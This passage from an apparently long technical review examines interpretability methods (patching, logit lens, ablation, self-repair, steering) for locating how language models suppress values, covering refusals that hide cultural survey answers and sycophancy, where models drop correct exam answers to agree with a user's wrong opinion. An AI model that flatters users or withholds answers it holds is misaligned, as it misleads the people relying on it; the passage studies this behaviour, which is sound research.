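The example assumes that contributions add up, that there is no normalisation, and that later layers respond to the patched state only under early redirection. No real model meets these conditions exactly. Every layer takes the stream as input, so a layer that lowers the disfavoured value might subtract a different amount once a patch has raised it. Under early redirection, the patch leaves the user's opinion in the prompt, so later attention heads may copy it to the answer position again. Recovery would then rise over several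 layers and could be mistaken for gradual suppression.

If recovery on the patching curve starts well before the lens curves for the pressured run and its control split, the patch must be removing something other than a lowered score. Chen and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where recovery began to rise around layer 12 and the lens curves split only after layer 16.

The choice of position also matters, because replacing the stream at every position in the prompt would remove all information about the pressure from the later layers' input. Recovery would then be 100% after any layer, under every account.

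### Why patching the last layer locates nothing

In the table above, the column for layer 8, the last layer, is the same for every account. Only the normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so a stream taken from the control run must produce the control answer, whatever happened earlier in the pressured run. A patch there only confirms that the two runs ended differently, which the researcher already knew from the answers. Wang and colleagues' last-layer test is open to this objection. High recovery at the last layer supports late gating only if recovery was still low one layer before.

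Patching only the last layer's contribution to the stream is more informative. In the example, this takes the late-gated run from −2 to +4, a 100% recovery. The other two runs reach only −1, a 17% recovery.

A late component that only passes on an earlier decision can look like a gate, because restoring its output can bring back an answer that earlier components worked out. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The circuit needs the head and both words, but restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the stored output already reflects the clean versions of everything before it.

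### Direct logit attribution and ablation

Direct logit attribution measures each component's direct share of the logit gap. It takes little compute, with a single pass per prompt, so it is a useful first step. In the eight-layer example, it identifies the late gate by a difference of −6 from the control run at layer 8. But it can't distinguish gradual suppression from early redirection, because both produce a difference of −1 in each of layers 3 to 8. Layer 2 shows no difference in either case, even though it causes all the later differences under early redirection.

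Ablation can find such a cause. Setting layer 2's output to zero in the early-redirected run removes the signal, and the gap ends at +3.5. Zeroing layer 8 in the late-gated run also gives +3.5. Under gradual suppression, no single layer has much effect, and zeroing any one of layers 3 to 8 only moves the gap from −2 to −1.5.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these on one scale, using a task in which the model judges statements true or false. At +1 a component keeps its normal activation, at 0 it no longer distinguishes a true statement from its false counterpart, and at −1 it has the counterpart's activation. Where zero and mean ablation fall on this scale depends on the data, so two ablations of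 the same neuron can remove different amounts of the relevant signal.

Testing every component also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that each one usually needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that this shortcut can fail inside attention. If several positions carry nearly the same information, lowering the attention score for one shifts weight to the others, and the output barely changes. The gradient for that score is then close to zero, even when the output is highly sensitive to the attention weight itself. A low gradient is therefore weak evidence that a head can be ruled out.

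### Self-repair

A larger problem with ablation is that the rest of the model may compensate for the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. In most cases the total effect was smaller, though it ought to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output.

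Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the same answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

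Evidence for a gate needs a matched run with no pressure to withhold the answer, because these late MLPs lowered the leading answer's score even on ordinary factual prompts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families. It varied widely between tokens and was usually partial, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

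Part of it needs no later component at all. Removing a head usually shrinks the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If that number changes from $s$ to $s'$, the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a ratio of just 1.02 adds 0.3, which turns an expected drop of 0.5 into one of about 0.2. The logit gap is much less exposed to this. The same ratio moves a gap of −2 by only −0.04 before the head's own effect is counted. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the vector's size most, or freezing the normalisation.

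Compensation can be nearly complete when a model has backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that mainly supply the right name in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The margin between the two names, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight backup heads took over. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To find backups, the method measures each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and with them removed, then ranks heads by the increase. The ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from measurements on the intact model was 0.665.

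If a suppression mechanism had backups like these, ablating its main heads would barely release the disfavoured value, so a real gate would appear to be absent. Suspected components are therefore worth ablating together as well as one at a time.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components that seem to compensate for an ablated one were opposing it all along, rather than switching on after the damage. On their account, the opposition is proportional to the ablated component's signal, so weakening the signal weakens the opposition. They tested 81 neurons and similar directions in four models. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict varied reliably with the strength of the upstream signal, roughly linearly within the signal's natural range. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on.

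One of the opposing neurons, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, worked against the correct verdict by 5.7 logits (summed over a true and a false statement) while the model was answering correctly and under no pressure. As the researchers reversed the upstream signal more strongly, the neuron came to support the correct verdict by 8.7 logits. A neuron like this would be easy to mistake for a late gate if it were found only in a pressured run.

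The studies also disagree about how much normalisation compensates for an intervention. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to it at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The studies used different measures and tasks, and swapping one or two neurons probably changes the vector's size less than removing a whole head does.

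### Damage that resembles recovery

An intervention can also close the logit gap by disrupting the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the run receiving the patch probably gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that pushes the model towards guessing will lower that probability and so narrow the gap. In the eight-layer example, a patch that scrambled the model and left the two answers equally likely would give a gap of 0 and a recovery of 33%, the same as patching after layer 4 under gradual suppression. Looking at each answer's logit separately helps show whether the disfavoured value's logit rose or only its rival's fell.

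Another check is to add or remove a random vector of the same size at the same layer. The real intervention has to do clearly better than this random-direction control. Rana's late shifts towards the right answer passed this test easily.

Matching the size alone is a fairly weak control, because a random direction may hardly affect the output. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control for sets of heads, searching 5,000 random sets of three and keeping the 16 that best matched the main IOI heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets, the score for finding the known backups fell to 0.40, slightly below chance. A comparable test of a supposed gate would remove other components at the same depth that disturb the output equally, and check whether removing them also releases the disfavoured value.

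### Where a behaviour can be changed and where it is produced

Passing a random-direction control shows that an intervention is specific, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour at that point. In the eight-layer example, adding 6 to the gap at layer 8 gives the control result under every account, even when the cause is a signal from layer 2. Late steering works partly because little computation remains to undo it. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat locating a behaviour and steering it as separate steps.

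The main attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI) help the intact model produce the right name, yet removing them hardly changes that name's margin over the wrong one. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour arises elsewhere. Successful steering is also weak evidence that the behaviour arises where the vector was added. Patching in activations from a matched run gives better evidence than either method, because it uses states that the model computes itself.

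### What a decisive experiment needs

An experiment that could decide between the accounts would need five things.

1. Matched runs, which put the same question in the same format and differ only in the pressure. Random noise is a poor substitute for a matched prompt. In the IOI task, restoring one group of heads fully recovered the right answer after Zhang and Nanda had swapped a name, but only about half of it after they had added noise. Matching is harder for moral and cultural values, since removing the sensitive topic from a survey question turns it into a different question.

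2. A sweep over all layers, one at a time, at the answer position, with a layer-wise readout for comparison. Patching several neighbouring layers together can exaggerate a peak. In tests of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda typically found peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

3. Component-level ablation of heads and MLPs, alone and in groups, in both the pressured and the control run. The experiment should include random controls and check for self-repair.

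4. A base model, meaning the same model before instruction and safety training. If the same components lower the disfavoured value by the same amount there, later training did not install them. Ahmad and colleagues found that the base versions of their models showed the same pattern of opposition.

5. A neutral-content control, in which the added text has the same form as the pressure but favours no answer. This shows whether any extra remark would have shifted the result. A question whose content favours neither answer is also useful, because it exposes output bias, which the recovery score cannot detect. If layer 8 subtracted a further 3 in every run of the example, the control gap would end at +1 and the pressured gap at −5, but every recovery percentage would stay the same. For a related purpose, Chen and colleagues swapped the letters of two answer options without stating any opinion.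 The correct letter changed, so heads that mattered in this comparison as well as under pressure probably belong to the general machinery for choosing an answer.

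## Moral and cultural values the model does not state

Survey questions about morality have no undisputed right answer, so a researcher who suspects that a model is holding back an answer needs a reference from outside the model. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of *The Alignment Veto*, uses 1.53 million human answers from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index as that reference. The researchers asked 26 models 864 questions from those surveys, for 16 countries, and compared the models' answers with each country's average.

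They first sorted the questions by how likely they thought safety training was to cause a refusal. This gave 47 benign questions (on the importance of family, for example), 788 moderate ones and 29 sensitive ones, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. GPT-5, however, refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, and its answers to them were the most accurate in the study.

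The wording of the questions also affected how often the models refused to answer. Each question came in a neutral form, a persona form ("Imagine you are" a national of the country) and an observer form, which asked how an average national would respond. Across all the models, English persona prompts led to refusals on 24.1% of the sensitive questions, and observer prompts on 17.6%.

### Reading an answer at the moment of refusal

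A refusal usually opens with a word such as "I" or "As". The model still gives every other token a logit at that position, including the digits that stand for the survey options. Zahraei and colleagues took the final logits at the first generated token, dropped everything except the valid options and applied the softmax to what remained. If $q_k$ is the resulting probability of option $k$, the average answer is

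$$\hat{y} = \sum_k k\,q_k .$$

The score is then the closeness of $\hat{y}$ to the country's survey average $y$, relative to the length of the answer scale:

$$S = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}} .$$

Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on "I" and divides the last 1% over a four-point scale as 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.1%. After rescaling, these become 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%, with an average of 2.6. If people in that country average 3.0, the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87.

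On the sensitive questions, the distributions from refusals scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. The refusals scored higher in 19 of the 23 models with alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues take this as evidence for an output gate, which they call the alignment veto.

The readout gives little evidence about where such a gate would be. It comes from the last layer, so the model's preferences among the options are still present at the end of the network. Whatever produces the refusal must leave those preferences largely intact, either by raising the refusal words above all the digits (outscoring) or by lowering all the digits together (suppression proper). Rescaling over the digits removes the information needed to tell these apart.

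### Weighing the answer scores

The comparison of 0.718 with 0.690 mixes two kinds of number. The figure for a refusal is an average over options and can take any value, while a stated answer is normally a whole number and can't exactly match a survey average such as 2.6. A fairer comparison uses the averaged logits on both sides and matches refusals with answers to the same question. This gives a gap of 0.025, still in favour of the refusals (p = 0.025). On moderate questions the gap is −0.007, so a general tendency to score better at refusals can't explain the 0.025 gap.

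Uncertainty is a harder problem. People's answers vary, and their average often lies away from the ends of the scale, so an uncertain model's flatter scores can bring it closer to both the average and the spread of human answers even if it has no information about the country. Zahraei and colleagues also compared whole distributions and again found the refusals closer to the human data, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer) of 0.259 against 0.320. Flatter scores could also reduce this divergence.

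They also tested more directly whether the unstated answer belongs to the country in the prompt. For each refusal, they compared the probability the model gave to that country's majority answer with the probability it gave to other countries' majority answers. For most models the difference was zero or slightly positive, so the distributions behind the refusals contain only a weak signal about the particular country. What the model leaves unstated may be closer to a regional or generic opinion.

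Mislabelled refusals did not produce the gap. Human annotators checked 500 responses that the automatic judge had marked as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often a number after a disclaimer. When the researchers removed such responses throughout the data, the gap rose from 0.025 to 0.030.

The effect may not extend beyond the 29 questions. To test their selection, Zahraei and colleagues had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity and took the top quarter, 222 questions that included all of the original 29. On this wider set, the mean gap was zero (p = 0.994), although the full distributions were still somewhat closer to the human data at refusals. The researchers take this to mean that the veto applies only to the narrow range of topics that safety training targets. That is plausible, but the main result then depends on questions they chose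 themselves.

Single questions are too noisy to support any conclusion. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the sensitive questions on one model, Tulu-3-8B after preference training, first with the option labels reversed and then with letters in place of digits. Reversing the labels moved a question's score by 0.147 on average, and using letters moved it by 0.099. These changes are four to six times the gap of 0.025. Reversal also raised the scores by 0.070 on average. This shift cancels out if it affects refusals and answers equally, but it may not. The researchers treat the scores as evidence only about groups of questions.

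That noise also makes it hard to say which topics the models suppress. The study counts 11 of the 29 questions as suppressed, because the models refuse them often but do well when they answer. Stated answers on homosexuality and gender equality have the same average score, 0.58, and only the refusal rates clearly differ, at 42% for homosexuality and 22% for gender equality. Yet the study treats homosexuality as a typical suppressed topic and gender equality as one on which the models are simply wrong.

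The observer prompts provide better behavioural evidence. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with a Jordanian persona refused to say whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. When prompted as an observer, it answered 3 on a four-point scale, the Jordanian average. If observer prompts release accurate answers that a gate was blocking, the remaining refusals should be less accurate than the stated answers. They were, and only for sensitive questions. Still, predicting what Jordanians think is a different task from speaking as one, and the model may compute the two answers differently.

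### Refusal across the training stages

Several of the models were available at successive stages of training, so the researchers could track how refusal developed. Pretraining produces the base model, which developers usually then fine-tune on example responses. They may also apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, followed by reinforcement learning. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, asked sensitive questions with persona prompts in English.

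| Stage | Refusal rate | Score of stated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The base model's 20.5% refusal rate is probably not safety behaviour, because the judge counted any failure to give a scale value as a refusal, and base models often fail to give one on benign questions too. From the second stage onward, refusals nearly quadruple while the stated answers get slightly better. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the later stages add a filter and leave the underlying knowledge intact.

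The score in the last column covers only the questions the model still answers, so it could hold steady because the model has begun to refuse questions it would have got wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the researchers checked the questions the model answered at all four stages, and the score still rose from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO. This addresses the selection problem for answered questions. But if training erased anything, the loss would show on the refused questions, which this check excludes. Detecting it would require comparing the base model's answer scores with the final model's on the refused questions.

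### Evidence from the layers

Zahraei and colleagues used five methods to look for the gate inside models with 32 layers. The results point to several depths.

| Method | Model | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for differences between countries | Seven trained checkpoints | 2–3 and 28–32 | Weak positive signal early, negative scores late |
| Logit lens, sensitive minus moderate questions | Tulu-3-8B | 12–17 | Gap grows from layer 12 and peaks at 17 |
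| Logit lens, same comparison | OLMo-3-7B | 1 | Gap peaks at once |
| Sparse autoencoder | Tulu-3-8B | 17 | One feature that responds mainly to sensitive questions |
| Intervention on a refusal direction | Tulu-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | Refusals fall at every layer |
| Activation patching between countries | Tulu-3-8B | 18 | 42 of 48 refusals become answers |

The probe results are the main evidence for a change near the output. The researchers subtracted each question's average from the target, so the probe had to predict how countries differ and could not succeed by recognising the question. They scored it with R-squared, which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the mean:

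$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} .$$

The score was between 0.06 and 0.14 at layers 2 and 3, and negative at layers 28 to 32. The study describes this as an inversion, in which the direction that encodes cultural differences in the early layers has reversed.

A negative R-squared means only that the probe did worse than guessing the mean. Suppose that the predictions have the right average, that their correlation with the truth is $\rho$ and that their spread is $s$ times the spread of the true values. Then

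$$R^2 = 2\rho s - s^2 .$$

With a correlation of 0.1 and a relative spread of 0.3, the score is −0.03, even though the correlation is positive. Overfitted probes often score like this on new data. A reversed encoding would not lower the score of a probe retrained at each layer. Only a probe trained on an early layer and then frozen could show a reversal, by giving a negative correlation in the late layers.

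The early signal is also limited as evidence, because the prompt names the country and a probe at layer 2 can associate that name with typical survey answers before the model has computed anything about the question. The researchers did not probe a base model. Its late scores might be just as negative, in which case alignment training would not be the cause.

The logit lens gap in this study is the average digit the lens predicts on sensitive questions minus the average on moderate ones, not the gap between a held-back answer and a refusal. In the final Tulu model it reaches −0.35 at layer 17, which the study treats as the peak of suppression. But the digits mean different things on different questions, and a low digit is sometimes the accurate answer. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the survey averages for terrorism in Egypt and homosexuality in Libya are both 1.1. A model that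 represents those opinions correctly would produce lower digits on such questions.

The gap also does not track refusal through training. In Tulu, it shrinks from −0.67 after DPO to about half that size in the final model, while excess refusal on sensitive questions rises. The peak at layer 1 in OLMo is even harder to interpret because the logit lens is least reliable in the first layers.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder scores how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is present. The version in this study keeps the 32 strongest and sets the others to zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the original vector:

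$$h \approx b + \sum_{i \in \text{top } 32} f_i(h)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. With so few features active at once, each tends to respond to something a person can recognise. A researcher can then remove a single feature by subtracting $f_i(h)\,d_i$ from the residual stream, and observe the effect.

Zahraei and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 17 of Tulu and picked the feature that best distinguished sensitive questions from the rest. In their reference run, it fired on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, fewer than 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the benign ones. They repeated the training from 30 random starting points and removed the best feature each time. The predicted digit on sensitive questions rose by 0.292 on average, but it rose in only 16 of the 30 runs, so a few large effects could account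 for much of the average. The digit for benign questions never changed, as expected, since the feature does not fire on them.

Other details weaken the case that this feature is a gate. The autoencoder learned its 8,192 features from at most 1,000 activations. The researchers chose this feature because it tracked sensitive topics, so it may only detect those topics. They measured its effect with the logit lens at layer 17, not in the model's responses, and a higher digit does not mean fewer refusals. Comparable features in OLMo and Llama had no reliable effect.

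The last two methods do measure generated text. Researchers often describe refusal with a "refusal direction", the difference between the average activation when a model refuses and the average when it responds. In Llama, changing the strength of this direction at one layer moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. In the sweep over layers, intervening at any single layer cut refusals by 80–100% in Tulu and by 95–100% in Llama. Because the effect was nearly the same at every layer, the sweep gives almost no information about where refusal is located.

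Random directions also removed most refusals. At layer 17 of Tulu, they cut refusals by 88% on average, while the refusal direction eliminated them, a difference of two or three questions out of the 20 tested per layer. In Llama, the refusal direction did not do significantly better than the random control at any layer. Much of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

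Locating a gate requires a matched comparison, and patching came closest to providing one. The researchers found questions that Tulu, after DPO, answered for one country and refused for another. They then copied the layer 18 activations from the answering run into the refusing run, and the model switched to answering in 42 of 48 pairs. When they copied activations the other way, it switched to refusing in only 7 of 48.

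In Tulu, a patch at a relative depth of 0.56 usually changed the outcome, whereas in the eight-layer example with late gating, a patch halfway through the network restored nothing. If the Tulu patch covered only the answer position, this result counts against a gate that works independently in the last few layers. The information that decides between answering and refusing would already be in the residual stream at that depth, even if later layers carry out the decision. If the patch covered every position, it would replace all the information about the country, and the result would not be evidence about depth.

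The reverse result fits neither reading well. If the stream at layer 18 contained a clear signal to refuse, copying it into an answering run should usually have caused a refusal. General disruption would produce the same imbalance, since random disturbances also push Tulu towards answering. Copying activations from another country for which the model refuses to answer would be a useful control, because disruption would also produce answers in that case. The 48 pairs come from only eight questions, and the count records whether the model answered, not whether it gave the right answer for the country. The model could have given the opinion of the country that supplied the activations.

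Zahraei and colleagues think gating and erasure may coexist, with alignment training both blocking a value's expression and partly counteracting its representation. They think blocking dominates on sensitive questions. Their evidence for erasure is the negative probe scores, which don't establish it. A loss of information between layer 3 and layer 28 would not be erasure anyway, because the trained model would still represent that information in its early layers.

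Several of the results cluster around layers 17 and 18, but they aren't independent. The reported Tulu autoencoders used only layer 17, so they could not have revealed an effect at any other layer, and the researchers tried patching only at layer 18. These layers are just past the middle of the network. Tulu-3-8B derives from Llama-3.1-8B, in which Rana found that factual answers become readable at layer 15. If survey answers form at a similar depth, the model would start turning towards refusal almost as soon as it had an answer. This would fit early redirection or the start of gradual suppression better than a gate at the output.

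### When two values conflict

A value can also go unstated because the model acts on a competing one. In one example, a user asks for a glowing five-star review of a cousin's café but admits to never having been there. A model that writes the review puts helpfulness ahead of honesty, the disfavoured value here. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, used requests like this to test whether they could predict from a model's activations which value it would favour. In the main experiments, a system prompt specified which value to put first. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved each value.

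Their readout places all the values on one shared axis in activation space. If $z(h)$ is the position of the stream along that axis and $\lambda_i$ is a number, or loading, learned for value $i$, the predicted priority of value $i$ over value $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\, z(h) .$$

A positive result predicts that the response will favour value $i$. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the readout worked at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its accuracy at ranking responses that broke the stated priority above those that followed it was 0.85 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. Using the whole response raised this only to 0.88–0.90. A predictor given only the value that the system prompt favoured reached 0.70 to 0.78.

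The priority can therefore be read early in the text, but this does not show how early in the network it can be read. Che and Wu let each readout use whichever layer worked best on the training data, and they give no layer-by-layer curve. An earlier version of the paper used fixed layers at relative depths of about 0.71 to 0.92 in three Qwen2.5 models. Prediction worked best at those layers, but the priority may first appear well before them.

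They tested steering at a single layer, layer 12 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing the stream one way rather than the other along a value direction changed the difference between the judge's two scores by 52.5 points on average, while random directions had little effect. This ranged from 15 points for honesty against wellbeing to 86 for privacy against autonomy. The shared axis partly overlaps with the refusal direction in this model, but removing the refusal direction left most of the prediction intact, so a model's choice between values is not just a choice about whether to refuse.

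These results can't show whether the losing value falls or the winning value rises. Adding 10 to every loading $\lambda$ leaves every $m_{ij}$ unchanged, so the method can't measure the level of honesty or helpfulness separately. Likewise, a 50-point change in the steering results could mean that the response became 50 points more honest, 50 points less helpful, or 25 points of each. The judge scored the two values separately, so reporting both scores would resolve this for the responses, though not for the activations.

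Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values that a model expresses unprompted with values that a system prompt tells it to express. They used ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition. For each value and condition, they subtracted the average activation of responses that did not express the value from the average of those that did. Adding the resulting vectors to the model's activations as it ran changed its answers most when done in the middle layers. The values are easiest to influence there, but conflicts between them may be settled in other layers.

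The prompted and unprompted vectors for the same value overlapped only partly. On an English questionnaire with a six-point scale, the prompted vectors raised the target value by 2.44 points, or by 1.31 after the researchers removed what they shared with the unprompted vectors. In the same test, the effect of the unprompted vectors fell from 1.86 points to 0.23. Prompting therefore appears to add something that the unprompted vectors lack. This is another reason for caution about the observer prompts, since an answer that appears only under a new prompt may not be the one the model was holding back before.

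Han and colleagues also steered models on dilemmas between two values and had a judge compare each steered response with an unsteered one. A higher win rate shows that the target value became more prominent, but not what happened to the other value. On a benchmark of harmful and power-seeking behaviour, steering towards power increased power-seeking and steering towards benevolence reduced it, which hints that an opposed value can fall. However, these effects came from adding a vector from outside, and a model may resolve its own conflicts differently.

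Attention heads show little sign that values directly oppose each other. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every head to distinguish, for example, harmless from harmful responses and honest from dishonest ones. The best heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers. Some heads were useful for more than one value. In the heads shared by honesty and harmlessness, the two values' directions were mostly close to perpendicular, and they pointed partly against each other in only a few heads.

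Ma and colleagues then nearly silenced the top 15% of heads for each value. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of honest answers fell from 68% to 21%, but to 57% when they did the same to random heads. The contrast was less consistent for harmlessness, and in two of the six models silencing random heads did at least as much damage on one of the two benchmarks. The top heads seem to support a value's expression, because silencing them weakened it. Silencing heads that held a value back would strengthen it.

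Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, identified individual neurons that were more often active when a prompt described a value, and others that were more often active when it described the opposite. They shifted a model's responses towards the value by amplifying the first group and suppressing the second in the same run. Doing each separately would show how much of the shift comes from strengthening the value and how much from weakening its opposite.

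## Correct answers overridden by a user's opinion

Sycophancy includes flattery and agreement with a mistaken user, but most research on its internal workings is about agreement. In these cases, a model that can answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer because the user has endorsed it. The correct answer is the disfavoured value, and the user's suggestion is the expressed value.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice exam questions, and the matched run is the same question without the opinion.

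### Wrong hints on exam questions

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

These rates overstate how often an opinion displaced a correct answer, because they include questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and a model guessing at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options' letters or texts. The model changed its answer on 32.8% of these questions in response to at least one of the three possible wrong opinions.

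To follow the competing answers through the network, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and kept only the logits of the four option letters. They then rescaled these so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{z_x - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min}} .$$

Multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves this "decision score" unchanged, so pure sharpening can't distort it. But the score also discards how far one option leads the others. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same scores as logits of 0, 5, 10 and 15. A high average score therefore means only that an option tends to come near the top of the four.

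In Llama, the scores with and without a user's opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19 of 32, and with the opinion the correct option never gained a strong lead. Wang and colleagues comment that the opinion prevents a preference for the correct answer from emerging, which describes early redirection. They also call this an override of learned knowledge, but an override needs an answer that is already in place.

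They also propose a second stage, in which the model's representations diverge after its preference has shifted. Their evidence is that the KL divergence between the lens's predictions with and without the opinion stays negligible through the middle layers and rises steeply towards the end. This measure covers the whole vocabulary, so sharpening could account for the late rise without a separate stage.

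Their patch at layer 32 cut sycophantic answers by 36% in Llama, but a last-layer patch can't settle the matter.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

When a hint moves the model's answer from D to B, the pressured run differs from its control both in the prompt, which contains an opinion, and in the letter the model is about to output. If a component behaves differently in the two runs, the change could be related to either difference. To distinguish between these possibilities, Chen and colleagues added a third run, shown here for a question whose correct answer is helium.

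| Run | User's opinion | Option B | Option D | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Hydrogen | Helium | D |
| Deceptive | The answer is B | Hydrogen | Helium | B |
| Label-swapped | None | Helium | Hydrogen | B |

In the real prompts, the option texts stay in place and the two letters swap. The label-swapped run also moves the answer from D to B, but only because B now labels the correct option.

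Under the logit lens, the logits of the four answer letters separated only after layer 16. The correct letter then led in the plain run, and the user's letter led in the deceptive run. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval, in which the model writes an answer into the final position in a form the output matrix can decode.

Chen and colleagues then patched the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, from the plain run into each of the other two. In the label-swapped run, recovery jumped at layer 17, the layer where the lens showed answers appearing. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12, before there was any answer to restore. They attribute this earlier effect to the user's opinion, which the model had already registered.

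The opinion first changes the representation, in a form the logit lens can't detect, and the preference among the answers shifts afterwards. This is the reverse of the order Wang and colleagues proposed.

The depth at which answer retrieval begins is fairly well established. Chen and colleagues place it just after layer 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and just after layer 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B. In Llama and Gemma, retrieval begins one or two layers after factual answers became readable in Rana's study, although the two studies used different questions and readouts.

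### Heads that carry the opinion

Patching single attention heads revealed two groups. Up to layer 16 in Llama, some heads had a strong effect in the deceptive run but not in the label-swapped run. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. From layer 17 onward, the heads that mattered in one run also mattered in the other, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. These answer-retrieval heads help choose a letter with or without a hint.

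Linear probes on each head's output support this division. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one. In the plain run, they encoded neither. The answer-retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, so they seem to encode whichever answer the model is about to give.

Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the opinion always changed the answer, so the rate of sycophantic answers started at 100%. In Llama, replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run reduced that rate to 13.5%. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy under pressure by as much as 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6. The opinion was spread across more heads in the other two models, where replacing ten heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic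 in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

For each question, the experiment used the wrong option that shifted the model most, and it dropped questions where the model did not change its answer. These figures therefore explain how a user's opinion overrides a correct answer, but not why the model sometimes keeps its answer.

A simpler explanation would be that the heads copy text. The user's opinion takes the form "I believe the answer is (B)", and the prompt ends with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (". Transformers contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what followed it. An induction head would produce B here without representing anyone's opinion.

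Chen and colleagues tested whether the opinion heads in Llama were only copying the user's answer. None of the ten main heads behaved like an induction head on random repeated tokens. Eight of the ten stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without using its letter or content words (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element"). Eight of the ten also recurred with free-form trivia questions, which have no letters to copy, and eight of the ten recurred when the user first rejected the model's correct answer and then proposed another.

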